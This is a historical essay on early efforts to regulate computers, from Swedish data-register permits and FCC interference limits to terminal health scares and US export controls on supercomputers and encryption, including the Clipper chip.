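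In the chapter *Safeguards for Privacy*, the committee called a federal agency that would register or license every automated system the "strongest" option. It rejected the idea partly because an enormous number and variety of institutions used such systems, which differed greatly in purpose, complexity and setting. Any harm depended as much on those differences as on the computer. The committee also doubted that the country needed such a large agency or that the public would support one. It said licensing would be "extremely complicated, costly, and might uselessly impede desirable applications". But it was happy for existing regulators to enforce safeguards in the industries they already supervised, such as insurance and hospitals.

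Sweden's experience soon supported the point about numbers. The United States had about 26 times Sweden's population, so if Americans had kept as many registers per person, a federal licensing agency would have received about 380,000 applications in its first year. Nine-tenths of them would have been for files that nobody was worried about.

The committee did not want to rely on general law either, the approach Dickinson recommends for new technologies, because it concluded that existing law, left to evolve naturally, would not protect people. Someone whom a bank or employer had turned down might never discover that a wrong entry in a file was the cause, and those who did could rarely prove enough loss to make a lawsuit worthwhile. The members admitted that lawsuits might also be rare because nobody had been hurt badly enough to sue.

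The committee proposed a code of fair information practice instead of licences, covering all automated personal data systems, public and private. No organisation could keep a system secret. People could find out what a record contained and how the organisation used it, and could have mistakes corrected. An organisation would need consent to use information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, and would have to make sure that the data were reliable and guard against misuse. Nobody would need permission to start a system, but those who broke the code would face criminal penalties, court orders and claims for damages, including punitive damages and class actions. The committee expected compliance to take more management attention than money.

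*History of the Privacy Act of 1974* lists the committee's report among the act's more significant influences. But both the Senate bill, described in *Senate Report No. 93-1183*, and the final act set standards for the files of the executive branch. The Senate had also wanted an independent Privacy Protection Commission, but Congress settled for a temporary body to study the subject. The act did not cover the files of employers, banks, insurers, shops or mailing-list companies. Credit bureaus were the main private businesses with federal rules for their files, under a separate law that Congress had passed in 1970.

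These omissions make the American case hard to judge. The committee had warned about private files and proposed a remedy that required no licences, but Congress applied it only to the federal government. The United States still has no general privacy law. Belli's complaint about late privacy laws concerns the kind of private record-keeping that Congress left out. The act gave people new rights against federal agencies, but it created no permanent commission to check that agencies respected those rights.

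### Did permits build trust?

In *AI Regulation*, Noll (2024) cites this period as a reason not to regulate AI. He writes that politicians wanted to regulate IBM and digital computers, but "no practical form of regulation could be invented". That goes too far, since Sweden's permit system lasted 24 years and the American code became law for federal files. The narrower claim that requiring a permit for every register was impractical holds up better. The Swedish board said much the same in 1988, when it asked for clear duties with penalties for breaking them, similar to what the Americans had proposed in 1973.

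Defenders of permits can argue that the system had a lasting benefit. In 1976 the board conceded that notification would have been enough for 90% of registers, but argued that permits gave it a better knowledge of what organisations were doing. None of the 272 inspection visits in its first year led to a formal reprimand or special rules, which could mean that the permits had already corrected any problems or that there was little to find. The permit rule was more than a formality, since researchers complained that the board's decisions had severely restricted some projects. The board outlived the permits, and the 1998 law gave its supervisory work more weight.

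But a country could have a regulator without permits. The Danish committee studied Sweden's first year and unanimously preferred notification, partly because permit systems needed the most staff, but it still wanted a supervisory authority. Swedes also seem to have had plenty of trust before the act. Late in 1970, after weeks of hostile newspaper coverage, Statistics Sweden asked people about its census. About 71% thought it had been useful, and only 13% had felt uneasy about giving some of the details, although 35% feared that the data might leak. The agency was asking about its own work, so the answers may be too favourable, but they give no reason to think the permits created that trust.

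The better argument is that rules can win politicians' trust. In the spring of 1972 the Swedish parliament blocked money for a central register of the population until it had a data protection law to consider. Ilshammar concludes that the lack of rules had become an obstacle to computerisation, and that public control was needed to overcome the resistance. Once the law was in force, the use of registers could continue to grow. The American data centre met similar resistance in 1966, and its supporters had no legal safeguards to offer Congress.

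## Interference, health and job rules for personal computers

In 1979 Sweden exempted harmless files on home computers from its permit system. That autumn the US Federal Communications Commission required makers of home computers to limit the radio noise their machines gave off, and to prove by testing that they had done so, before selling them. Around the same time, unions and others warned that computer screens caused miscarriages and injured typists, and that the microprocessor would put millions of people out of work. Of these concerns, only radio noise led to a lasting federal rule in the United States.

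### Radio noise

A computer's circuits switch on and off rapidly, and the wires and metal parts attached to them can act as antennas that give off radio interference. One owner of the Altair kit wrote a program whose interference played a Beatles song on a nearby radio. The interference could also put bars across a television picture.

The FCC had recently dealt with interference from citizens band (CB) radios, cheap two-way sets that became a craze in the 1970s. *Waves Of Interference* (Smith, 2025) cites a 1977 news report that CB sets caused 83% of the television interference complaints the commission received. In its 1979 order on computers, the FCC said it mainly wanted to protect people from interference caused by a neighbour's machine. Buyers had little reason to pay extra for metal shielding that mostly helped the people next door, so competition alone was unlikely to solve the problem.

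There was already evidence that the warning was right. Since 1977, the electronics chain Radio Shack had sold the TRS-80, the most popular personal computer of the time. After television viewers and radio amateurs complained, it hired a laboratory to test the machine. According to *The TRS-80 Microcomputer RFI Testing Report* (2020), the laboratory found significant emissions, which in one case exceeded even the limits the industry then commonly accepted. But few homes had a computer yet, and the FCC's secretary argued for acting before makers sold "millions" more with little or no suppression, so the rule was partly precautionary. Collingridge's dilemma was mild here because engineers could measure the problem in a laboratory while the industry was still small.

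The FCC already had a stricter but narrower rule. According to Technics History's *The Home Computer Hybrids* (2026), limits adopted in 1972 applied only to devices that plugged into a television set, such as video games, and computer makers found ways around them. The TRS-80 came with its own screen. Apple left the television connection off the Apple II and gave the design for the missing part to a small firm, which sold it separately. Atari complied by encasing its computers in metal and leaving out open expansion slots, so every disk drive or printer needed its own control circuits, which made them expensive.

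Texas Instruments asked the FCC to approve a separate television adapter or to waive the rule. The FCC refused, so the company sold its 99/4 computer with a colour monitor for $1,150. A colour television of the same size sold for about $300, so the monitor may have accounted for roughly a quarter of the price. Texas Instruments sold about 25,000 of the computers in 1980, while Atari sold 200,000. The price was probably not the only reason, since buyers also disliked the keyboard and Texas Instruments allowed nobody else to publish software for the machine.

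Texas Instruments' petitions helped prompt the 1979 rule, which covered every personal computer but was much easier to meet, so its competitors got relief too. The old rule limited radio signal strength to 15 microvolts per metre at a distance of one metre, and the new one to 100 microvolts per metre at three metres. Signals at these frequencies weaken roughly in proportion to distance, so the new limit allowed signals about twenty times as strong. Some computers already met it without any special effort. Atari had expected its experience with the old rule to be what one of its engineers called an "unfair advantage", but was left with a costly design it no longer needed.

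The FCC set a strict limit for home computers, called Class B, and a looser one, Class A, for those sold only to businesses. The computer makers' trade association had drawn the same distinction in its 183-page response to the FCC in 1977, according to In Compliance Magazine's *A Historical Look Back*. The distinction suited firms that sold to offices, but it also made good technical sense because people watch television at home.

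To sell a home computer, a maker had to measure its emissions at a suitable site with a spectrum analyser, which shows signal strength at each frequency, and file the results with the FCC. A magazine complained that the FCC treated a machine with 8 kilobytes of memory, upgradable to 16, as two different computers. Testing was a fixed cost for each model, so Technics History counts very small makers among the losers, but there seem to be no figures on how many gave up.

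Radio Shack stopped making the original TRS-80, the Model I, at the end of 1980, although demand was still high. It consisted of separate units joined by cables, almost all of which radiated noise, and Reed, in *Why was the Model I discontinued?*, explains that this made a simple redesign nearly impossible. The company replaced it with the Model III, which had a single shielded case. The FCC did not force a recall, though people often say it did. Its interference rule applied to home computers made from January 1981, and makers could sell older stock until July 1982 if it carried a warning label. Radio Shack sold its remaining Model I stock within weeks. Apple needed only modest changes to the Apple II and kept its open slots, but it had to redesign the Apple III, which failed to comply.

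The FCC had already regulated personal computers by the time IBM launched its PC in August 1981, and sales went on growing rapidly. Sinofsky recalls that nobody thought the government urgently needed to step in when the Apple II and the IBM PC came out, but he had a broader problem in mind than the one the FCC addressed.

The best official figure on cost dates from 1996, when the FCC let makers vouch for their own tests and expected this to save the industry about $250 million a year in administrative expenses. That figure leaves out the cost of shielding and reflects a far larger market than in 1981. The same reform let firms assemble computers from approved components without testing the finished machine, which removed much of the burden on small assemblers.

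ARRL, the American association of radio amateurs, said in 1995 that FCC oversight had kept interference from home computers within "practicable limits". ARRL was not neutral, since its members gained from the rule and paid little of its cost. But the TRS-80, a best-selling computer, caused a lot of radio interference before the limits took effect, and its maker added shielding because it knew they were coming. The rule probably prevented a lot of interference, at a cost that fell hardest on the smallest firms.

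### Screens and miscarriages

In 1980 a cluster of birth defects came to light among babies whose mothers worked at the Toronto Star newspaper and used video display terminals, the screens and keyboards of office computers. Reports of other clusters followed, mostly of miscarriages. The suspected cause was the electromagnetic fields from the screens.

A cluster of miscarriages in one office is weak evidence that computer terminals caused them, because miscarriage is common. If 15% of pregnancies end in miscarriage, an office with ten pregnancies has about a 1% chance of at least five miscarriages. Among a thousand such offices, about ten would have a cluster that bad by chance, and those are the ones people would hear about. Most early studies found no clear effect, but two found a higher risk among women who said they used terminals for more than 15 or 20 hours a week.

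Researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a US government agency, designed a better test. *Investigation of Spontaneous Abortion Among Video Display Terminal Users* (Schnorr, Grajewski and colleagues, 1991) compared two groups of telephone operators in eight southeastern states. Directory assistance operators looked up numbers on terminals all day. General operators, who mostly connected long-distance calls, had similar hours, pay and supervision but used small displays without a picture tube. The researchers interviewed 2,430 women, found 882 pregnancies that met their criteria, calculated each woman's hours at a terminal from payroll records, and measured the fields at a sample of workstations.

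Miscarriages ended 14.8% of the pregnancies among women who used terminals and 15.9% among those who didn't. After adjusting for smoking, alcohol, thyroid disorders and earlier miscarriages, the odds of a miscarriage were 0.93 times as high for terminal users as for non-users, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 1.38. The rate was 17.2% for women who used terminals for up to 25 hours a week and 15.4% for those who used them for longer, whereas it would be expected to rise with use if terminals did harm. About half the general operators who, according to payroll records, had not used a terminal while pregnant said that they had. Earlier studies that relied on women's answers may have contained similar errors.

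The study could not rule out a small effect. It was large enough to detect a rise of about 65% in the odds of miscarriage, but its results were also consistent with a rise of a third. It covered only married women aged 18 to 33 and two models of terminal, and it was not designed to test whether stress caused miscarriages. A larger Danish study narrowed the range. A table in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia (2011) gives that study's odds ratio for miscarriage as 0.94, with a range of 0.77 to 1.14, and reports no increase in birth defects.

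Some doubt remained about terminals with unusually strong fields. A Finnish study, *Magnetic fields of video display terminals and spontaneous abortion* (1992), measured the fields of the terminals that bank and office clerks had used. The ILO Encyclopaedia concludes from its results and those of Schnorr and colleagues that any risk may come from a small proportion of terminals.

The warning was a false alarm for ordinary terminals. No federal rule limited the low-frequency fields that people feared, so a rule can't explain why the harm didn't appear. If a legislature had barred pregnant women from using terminals, many would have lost their usual work, with no benefit that these studies could detect.

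### Strained hands and necks

The same campaigners also warned that hours of typing at badly designed desks would injure people. Local laws on terminals dealt mainly with this risk. In 1988, Suffolk County, on Long Island in New York, passed the first such law to cover private employers. It applied to staff who used terminals for more than 26 hours a week at firms with more than 20 terminals. Employers had to provide suitable seating and lighting, give staff a 15-minute break or change of work every three hours, and pay 80% of the cost of eye tests and glasses.

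*Glued to the Tube* (Mogensen 1999), a history sympathetic to the unions, describes the struggle over the bill. The first version covered firms with five or more terminals. When the county executive complained about the burden on small businesses, the bill's sponsor raised the threshold, although the worst conditions were in smaller firms. The executive then vetoed the bill because it covered only large employers. His successor had promised to sign it but vetoed it after business leaders threatened to leave, and the legislature overrode him. New York Telephone announced a hiring freeze and said it would close an office with about 125 staff. According to Mogensen, the company had decided to cut back hiring before the law passed, and few if any firms left. A county survey found that most firms were complying, even though only one official, who also handled housing and sanitation, was responsible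 for the law.

Courts soon blocked Suffolk County's law, and in 1992 the New York Supreme Court, Appellate Division, in *ILC Data Device Corp. v. County of Suffolk*, confirmed that it was void because workplace safety was a matter for the state. San Francisco's ordinance required employers with 15 or more staff to provide adjustable equipment and regular breaks, and capped the cost of upgrading existing workstations at $250 each. In February 1992, less than three weeks after its first requirements took effect, a judge ruled that California's safety law overrode it, although the state agency had resisted regulating terminals for years. Both rulings were about whether local governments could regulate workplace safety, so neither depended on whether terminals were harmful.

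The evidence on who wanted the San Francisco law contradicts Sinofsky's guess about IBM. Two small firms sued to overturn it, and IBM and other large companies helped pay their legal fees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Overturns S.F.'s Landmark VDT Safety Law* (1992). One of the small firms said it was moving its headquarters largely because of the cost of compliance. The brokerage Charles Schwab also opposed the law, even though it could have raised smaller rivals' costs. Schwab said it already spent $1,000 to $3,000 per employee on workstations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *VDT Safety Rules Backed by S.F. Board* (1990). Pacific Bell, which had its own programme, feared a "patchwork of local laws". Large firms apparently cared more about avoiding different rules in every city than about any advantage over small ones. A rule on office furniture also did little to protect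 incumbents in the computer industry, since anyone could still build and sell a computer.

The dispute then moved to the federal government. In November 2000 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a standard that required employers in most industries to act when workers reported injuries from repetitive or awkward work. OSHA estimated the cost at about $5 billion a year, while an industry-backed group estimated $90 billion (Rappaport, 2002, *Ergonomics in the Workplace*, a report for Congress). Congress voided the standard in March 2001, before most of its requirements took effect, in its first use of a 1996 law that lets it cancel regulations by a simple majority.

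Whether the warning was right depends on which injury people meant. Reported cases of repetitive strain illness rose from 45,000 in 1986 to 185,000 in 1990, but these include meatpackers and factory workers as well as typists. Rappaport reports that a broader count of muscle and joint disorders peaked at 784,000 in 1992 and fell by about a quarter by 1999, without any federal standard. Unions credited OSHA's enforcement under its general powers and joint programmes with employers, while industry groups said the figures showed no epidemic.

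The feared link between computers and carpal tunnel syndrome, a painful compression of a nerve in the wrist, remains unproven. *Computer Use and Compressive Neuropathies of the Upper Limbs* (Vulpoi, Bistriceanu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main systematic reviews found the evidence inconclusive, with no link to keyboards and perhaps a small risk from heavy mouse use. One study that followed workers over time found the syndrome less common among computer users than among workers in other industries. There is stronger evidence that computer work causes pain in the neck, arms and hands.

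The warning about strain was therefore partly right, and American governments left the problem mostly to employers. In the European Community, a 1990 directive required employers to assess workstations, plan breaks and offer eye tests, and offices there kept buying computers. Countries count injuries differently, so it is hard to tell whether the directive reduced them.

### The jobs the microprocessor would end

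The warnings about jobs were the most sweeping. In 1978 a report to the French president by Simon Nora and Alain Minc suggested that computers could let banks cut their staff by 30% within ten years. French banks made no cuts on that scale. In 1979 *The Collapse of Work*, by the British union leader Clive Jenkins and his colleague Barrie Sherman, predicted that millions of jobs would disappear. British unemployment passed three million in the early 1980s, but mainly because of a deep recession and the decline of manufacturing.

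Governments did not limit microprocessors in response, and Britain subsidised firms that adopted them. Unions tried to control the change through bargaining. In Norway, the national union and employer federations signed an agreement in 1975 that gave workers the right to information about new computer systems and a say in how employers introduced them. Workers could also elect a representative to deal with computer questions. In Britain, the Trades Union Congress urged its members in 1979 to negotiate similar agreements that would bar new technology unless the union consented. White-collar unions signed many such agreements, but most promised consultation and very few gave the union a veto.

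These agreements probably made the change easier for the people they covered, but they can't explain why the microprocessor didn't cause mass unemployment. The United States had few of them, and employment there grew from about 99 million in 1980 to nearly 119 million in 1990.

In the Hardcore Software essay, Sinofsky goes further and says that technology has so far created jobs rather than destroyed them. The essay credits employers and community colleges with teaching people new skills, and says that spreadsheet skills went from prized to assumed in a couple of years. It offers no data, and research supports only part of the claim. The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found in 2003 that computers replaced workers in tasks that follow explicit rules, such as routine record-keeping, and made people who solve problems or deal with others more productive. Autor reported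 in 2015 that sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs had shrunk from 60% of American employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. Trade and offshoring also contributed.

The forecast of mass unemployment was wrong, but the narrower warning that typists and bookkeeping clerks would lose jobs was right, although the decline took decades instead of a few years. Employers and workers with degrees gained most. Capping the speed of microprocessors would have protected the clerks only by denying everyone else the machines, whereas retraining and income support could have helped the clerks directly.

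## Export limits on computers and encryption

The US government limited how fast a computer American firms could sell to some foreign countries without permission, though it never capped the speed of the computers that Americans could buy. It also limited the strength of the encryption that American firms could sell abroad. (Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it.) Both limits were export controls, which are rules that require a government licence to send goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. Both used a performance threshold, a number above which a legal control applies. Of the rules that governments adopted, these come closest to Sinofsky's imaginary caps.

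Officials worried more about enemies than about accidents. A fast computer could help a hostile country design nuclear weapons or track submarines, and strong encryption could stop American agencies from reading the messages of spies and criminals.

### A speed limit for exports

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up a committee, CoCom, to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Computer controls were fairly simple until the 1990s, because the world had only a few supercomputers and American firms made almost all of them, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). In 1984 the United States agreed with Japan, the other main producer, to coordinate sales to third countries.

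Regulators rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a maximum calculated from its design. A chip that completes five operations per clock cycle at 400 megahertz rates about 2,000 MTOPS, although the official formula also accounted for the size of the numbers involved. On a real task the chip might do far less, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

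From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Firms needed no licence to sell computers to the first, which included Western Europe and Japan, and could sell almost no fast machines to the fourth, which included Iran and North Korea. Most of the argument was about the third tier, 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Military buyers there faced a lower limit than civilians. In November 1997 Congress also required firms to notify the Commerce Department before selling a civilian in these countries any machine above 2,000 MTOPS. If any of four departments objected within ten days, the firm had to apply for a licence. The president could raise the notification threshold, but the change took effect only six months after he justified it to Congress in writing.

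These were the limits for countries such as China and Russia:

| From | Licence for civilian buyers above (MTOPS) | Other limits for the same countries (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Same for military buyers |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Same for military buyers |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Licence for military buyers above 2,000 |
| November 1997 | 7,000 | As before, plus notice of civilian sales above 2,000 |
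| August 1999 | 12,300 | Military and notice limits both 2,000 until January 2000, then 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Notice above 12,500 from August 2000 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | Same for military buyers; notice above 28,000 from February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Same for military buyers |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | Same for military buyers |

According to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office, presidents revised the limits seven times between 1993 and January 2002. The civilian limit doubled about once a year over the decade.

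The limit had to rise because ordinary computers were catching up with it. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), an earlier report with the same main title, lists the ratings of chips on sale in October 1999. A 733-megahertz Intel Pentium III was rated at 1,710 MTOPS, a 700-megahertz AMD Athlon at 2,130 and a 400-megahertz Motorola G4 at 2,469. Even a single home computer chip was rated at almost nine times the 1992 limit. Eight Pentium III chips of a type made for servers, working together, reached 8,983. Five years later, new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000.

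The government had a separate limit for chips sold on their own and raised it from 1,200 to 1,900 MTOPS in July 1999. In the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revised Microprocessor Rules* (1999), a Commerce official explained that regulators could not control chips found in almost every personal computer.

This history supports Sinofsky's point that a number chosen in one decade looks absurd in the next. But officials kept changing the number, which his thought experiment assumes they would not do. They usually had to change it in a hurry, though, and in 1999 they were a few months late.

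### The Power Mac G4

Apple launched the Power Mac G4 on 31 August 1999, at prices from $1,599. The narrator of its television advertisement, quoted in Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*, said that the US government had classified a personal computer as a weapon for the first time, and that Pentium PCs were harmless. In 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* still repeated the story that the Pentagon banned sales in 50 countries.

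TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* concludes that no official ever classed the G4 as a weapon. The Commerce Department ran the controls on computers, with the Pentagon as one of several reviewers, and treated computers as civilian goods with military uses. The G4 was rated at 2,469 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second). At that rating, Apple needed a licence to sell it to military buyers in the 50 third-tier countries and had to give notice of sales to civilians there. It did not need a licence for those civilian sales unless a department objected, because the civilian licence limit had risen to 12,300 MTOPS four weeks before the launch.

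Apple's complaint still had some merit, because a firm that sells a $1,599 computer through shops can hardly notify the US government about each customer and wait ten days. An Associated Press report of May 2000, reproduced in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000), quotes a speaker as saying that Apple could not market the G4 in more than 50 countries until the rules changed in January.

The government had already agreed to change the limits. The Federal Register (1999), the government's official journal, records that President Clinton sent Congress the report raising the notice level to 6,500 MTOPS on 26 July, five weeks before the launch. The delay came from a six-month wait that Congress had required in the 1997 law, and it lasted less than five months for Apple. Apple lost some sales in that time, but it used the limit in one of its best-known commercials. AMD's Athlon chip had passed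 the same limit, but AMD did not advertise this.

### What the computer limits achieved

According to GAO's 1999 report, the government approved the export of 4,092 fast computers to the third tier between November 1997 and August 1999, including 1,924 to China. Of the sales below the general licence limit, only 141 needed a licence because the buyer might have military connections, and 79 of those were to India. For the most part, the system recorded sales without stopping them.

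Export limits failed in some of the cases that mattered most. After the United States refused to approve computers for Russian nuclear work, Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM machines and installed them at Sarov, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town after two years of negotiation. In 1997, a Sun computer sold through a Hong Kong distributor turned up at a Chinese military research institute, and China returned it. China allowed no inspections after delivery until 1998, and in early 2002 American officials had a backlog of about 700 checks.

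Computer speed was only one factor in what weapons a country could build. Scientists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 MTOPS. Simulating a nuclear explosion takes computing power, but also data from real tests, which few countries have. A 1998 Energy Department study found that a computer's contribution depended on how complex the weapon was and how good the test data were. The controls could therefore slow a country that already had tested weapons and wanted smaller, more refined ones, but they did little to stop a country from building its first bomb.

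When the administration raised the limits in 1999, it listed military uses for the newly freed machines, including submarine detection, but said that the machines were too widely available to control. GAO could not find out what "widely available" meant. The Defense Department said that machines with four and eight processors would sell in the millions, but an industry study that the government had used predicted fewer than 750,000 sales in 2000.

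The justification for the 2002 increase was weaker still. It followed a letter from a coalition of computer firms, and the president's report named ten companies that would sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making such a machine. The industry had told officials that these servers would soon be widely available, and Commerce had not done a formal study of its own. This looks like a mild case of regulatory capture, although the computer industry wanted a looser rule, while the railways and oil refiners Stigler described wanted protection from competitors.

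The limits probably put fewer sales at risk than the industry suggested. The New York Times (1999) reported that computer makers feared losing billions of dollars of sales in China. But American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign rivals in third-tier countries, according to GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony on a 1998 study. Japan, home of the main rivals, had similar controls. Only about 6% of American exports of fast computers went to third-tier countries in 1996 and most of 1997. Even in 2004, China bought 3% of American exports of computers and parts.

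The performance measure eventually stopped working because buyers could link many cheap machines into a cluster whose combined speed passed the limit. In December 2005, the countries that had replaced CoCom with a looser arrangement agreed on a new way to calculate performance. Biden's AI order, since revoked, set a similar threshold for the computing used to train a model. The Commerce Department still applies export controls to software. In June 2026 it applied them to two of Anthropic's AI models, then lifted them at the end of the month, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

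### Why 40 bits was weak

A speed limit on computers leaves the permitted machines working normally. A limit on encryption works by making the product worse at its job.

An encryption key is a number, and each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A computer testing a million keys a second would try them all in less than 13 days, and a thousand such computers would need about 18 minutes. In 1976 the US government adopted a public standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), with 56-bit keys. The 16 extra bits multiply the work by 65,536, so the same thousand computers would need more than two years. With a 128-bit key they would need about 10^22 years.

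That arithmetic applies to a key that both sides keep secret, but strangers on the internet first need a way to agree on one. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a solution in 1976, and three mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed in 1977 with a system called RSA. In RSA, anyone can lock a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can open it. An eavesdropper who can split a very large number into its two prime factors can work out the private key. The key length is the size of that number, so RSA keys have to be much longer than shared secret keys, and 512 bits is a weak RSA key.

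Until 1996 the US government classified encryption products as munitions, because almost all their users had been soldiers and spies. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history by a research group that campaigns for strong encryption, reports that in 1994 the State Department would normally refuse an export licence for software with keys longer than 40 bits, although it was more lenient about products that protected financial information. The rules restricted exports of encryption software, but Americans could still send encrypted messages abroad.

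The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had also wanted to control research but had less success. *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019) describes how the Justice Department concluded in 1980 that applying the munitions rules to publications was unconstitutional. The NSA settled for asking academics to submit papers voluntarily, and by 1982 they had submitted 25 without any trouble. As a result, foreign firms could read American research and build products from it, while American firms had difficulty selling theirs abroad.

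### Three people and the munitions list

It was hard to distinguish an idea from a product. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk containing program code printed in the book. Officials let him export the book but not the disk. Karn sued, and a judge dismissed his claims in 1996.

In 1991, Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let ordinary people encrypt email and files on their own computers. People posted it only on American sites, but foreigners downloaded it. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years over possible export violations, then dropped the matter in 1996 without charges.

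Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had written, on paper and online. In 1995 he sued the government, arguing that program code is speech and that the First Amendment does not allow the government to require a licence before publication. A federal appeals court agreed with him in 1999 but later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules, so the lawsuit never produced a final ruling from a higher court on whether such licences were lawful.

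All three were individuals, and none was trying to sell anything. For a person like Bernstein, the requirement meant getting approval in advance, and it led to legal fees and years of uncertainty. As with Sweden's register permits, people who asked permission or published openly had the most trouble. Someone who quietly sent a copy of PGP to a friend abroad ran little risk.

### The Clipper chip

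In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried a different approach. It proposed a microchip for telephones, known as Clipper, that would give the public strong encryption while letting the police listen when they had legal authority. It did this through key escrow, an arrangement in which somebody else holds a copy of the key. It worked like this:

1. Each chip had its own permanent key. The government split a copy into two parts and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to the Treasury, so that neither could listen alone.
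2. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key and used it to scramble the conversation with Skipjack, a secret method designed by the NSA.
3. The chip also sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This held the temporary key, locked with the chip's permanent key, and the chip's serial number. It also held a 16-bit checksum, a short number that the receiving chip used to check that the field was genuine.
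4. Police with authority for a wiretap read the serial number, got both parts of the permanent key, unlocked the temporary key and listened to the call.

Skipjack was strong. A panel of outside experts, whom the government allowed to inspect it, estimated that the cost of breaking it by trying every key would take 36 years to fall to what breaking DES cost at the time. Skipjack's key had 80 bits, 24 more than DES's, so the cost of computing would have to halve 24 times, which takes 36 years if it halves every 18 months.

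The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994 and promised to buy large numbers of devices, hoping that the rest of the market would follow. Only two of the 320 comments sent to the standards institute were favourable, and a CNN/Time poll in March 1994 found that 80% of Americans opposed Clipper. Critics did not trust the government to hold the keys, and Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any competent criminal would choose a product to which the police had a key.

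In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that two people could use Skipjack's strong encryption and prevent the police from decrypting their calls by sending a fake access field. The receiving chip decrypted a call only if the access field passed a 16-bit checksum test, but a random fake had one chance in 65,536 of passing. Blaze generated fakes until one worked, which took about 40 minutes on average with the equipment he tested.

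The flaw was of limited practical use. Few people would wait 40 minutes before making a telephone call, though the trick was more practical for email, and it gave outsiders no way to eavesdrop. But the access field was the chip's main purpose, and an outsider had defeated it within months of the government's adopting the standard. Because Skipjack and the chip's workings were secret, few independent experts had been able to look for problems earlier. The FCC's rule on radio noise had set a limit and let engineers decide how to meet it, whereas the Clipper policy specified the design itself, so a mistake in the design was also a mistake in the policy.

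Few people bought a Clipper phone. Accounts differ on whether the industry supported the chip. Foley says that industry leaders did, hoping that escrowed keys would persuade the government to ease the export rules. Kehl and colleagues describe a joint protest by 26 large computer companies, including IBM, Apple and AT&T, though AT&T also agreed to put Clipper in its phones. Only one supplier made the chips, so the government's plan would have given that firm a lasting advantage.

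The administration then offered to let software companies export stronger encryption, with keys of up to 64 bits, if they arranged for government-approved bodies to hold the keys. Companies disliked this almost as much. In 1997 a group of experts, including Blaze, Diffie and one of the inventors of RSA, concluded that any such system would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than encryption without one. The European Commission rejected the idea the same year.

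### How the encryption limits ended

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended in a 1996 study that no law bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption. The study also found that officials could debate the policy without relying on classified information, which weakened the argument that critics would change their minds if they knew what the NSA knew. The council proposed relaxing export controls in stages, starting with products as strong as DES, rather than abolishing them.

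The government followed roughly that path. In late 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods. Officials then allowed longer keys, at first for companies that agreed to plan for key escrow and later without that condition. In September 1999 the White House announced that it would drop almost all export limits on encryption products sold to the public, whatever the key length. The new rules took effect in January 2000.

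Kehl and colleagues credit a campaign by companies, privacy groups and researchers, and it clearly mattered. But the controls were also getting harder to defend, because anybody could download PGP, foreign firms sold strong products, and several people had publicly cracked export-grade encryption by the late 1990s.

### What the controls cost and what they bought

The most quoted estimate comes from the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, which projected in 1998 that encryption controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over the next five years. The lower figure works out to $7 billion a year, more than four times Amazon's 1999 revenue. The government lifted the controls before most of those five years had passed, so nobody could compare the forecast with the result. A more cautious 1996 report by the Commerce Department and the NSA noted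 that some firms expected their export sales to rise a great deal if they could sell stronger products.

The harm we can observe from the export limits was more to security than to finances. Large companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Lotus made a strong version of their products for Americans and a weak or unencrypted one for everybody else. Many firms could not afford two versions, so they sold the weak one at home as well, which reduced the security of Americans, whom the export rule was not supposed to affect. According to Bernstein's blog, cr.yp.to, 95% of connections using SSL, the system that protects payments and passwords on websites, were limited to 512-bit RSA in the late 1990s.

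Some of that weakness outlasted the rule. Websites and browsers kept supporting export-grade encryption for old customers, and in 2015 researchers showed how attackers could use it. A browser and a secure website begin a connection by agreeing on a method of encryption. In the FREAK attack, announced that March, someone able to tamper with the connection changes the browser's request to ask for export-grade RSA. Many sites still offered a 512-bit key, and a bug made many browsers accept it. The attacker could factor the key in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing power, then read the traffic or impersonate the site.

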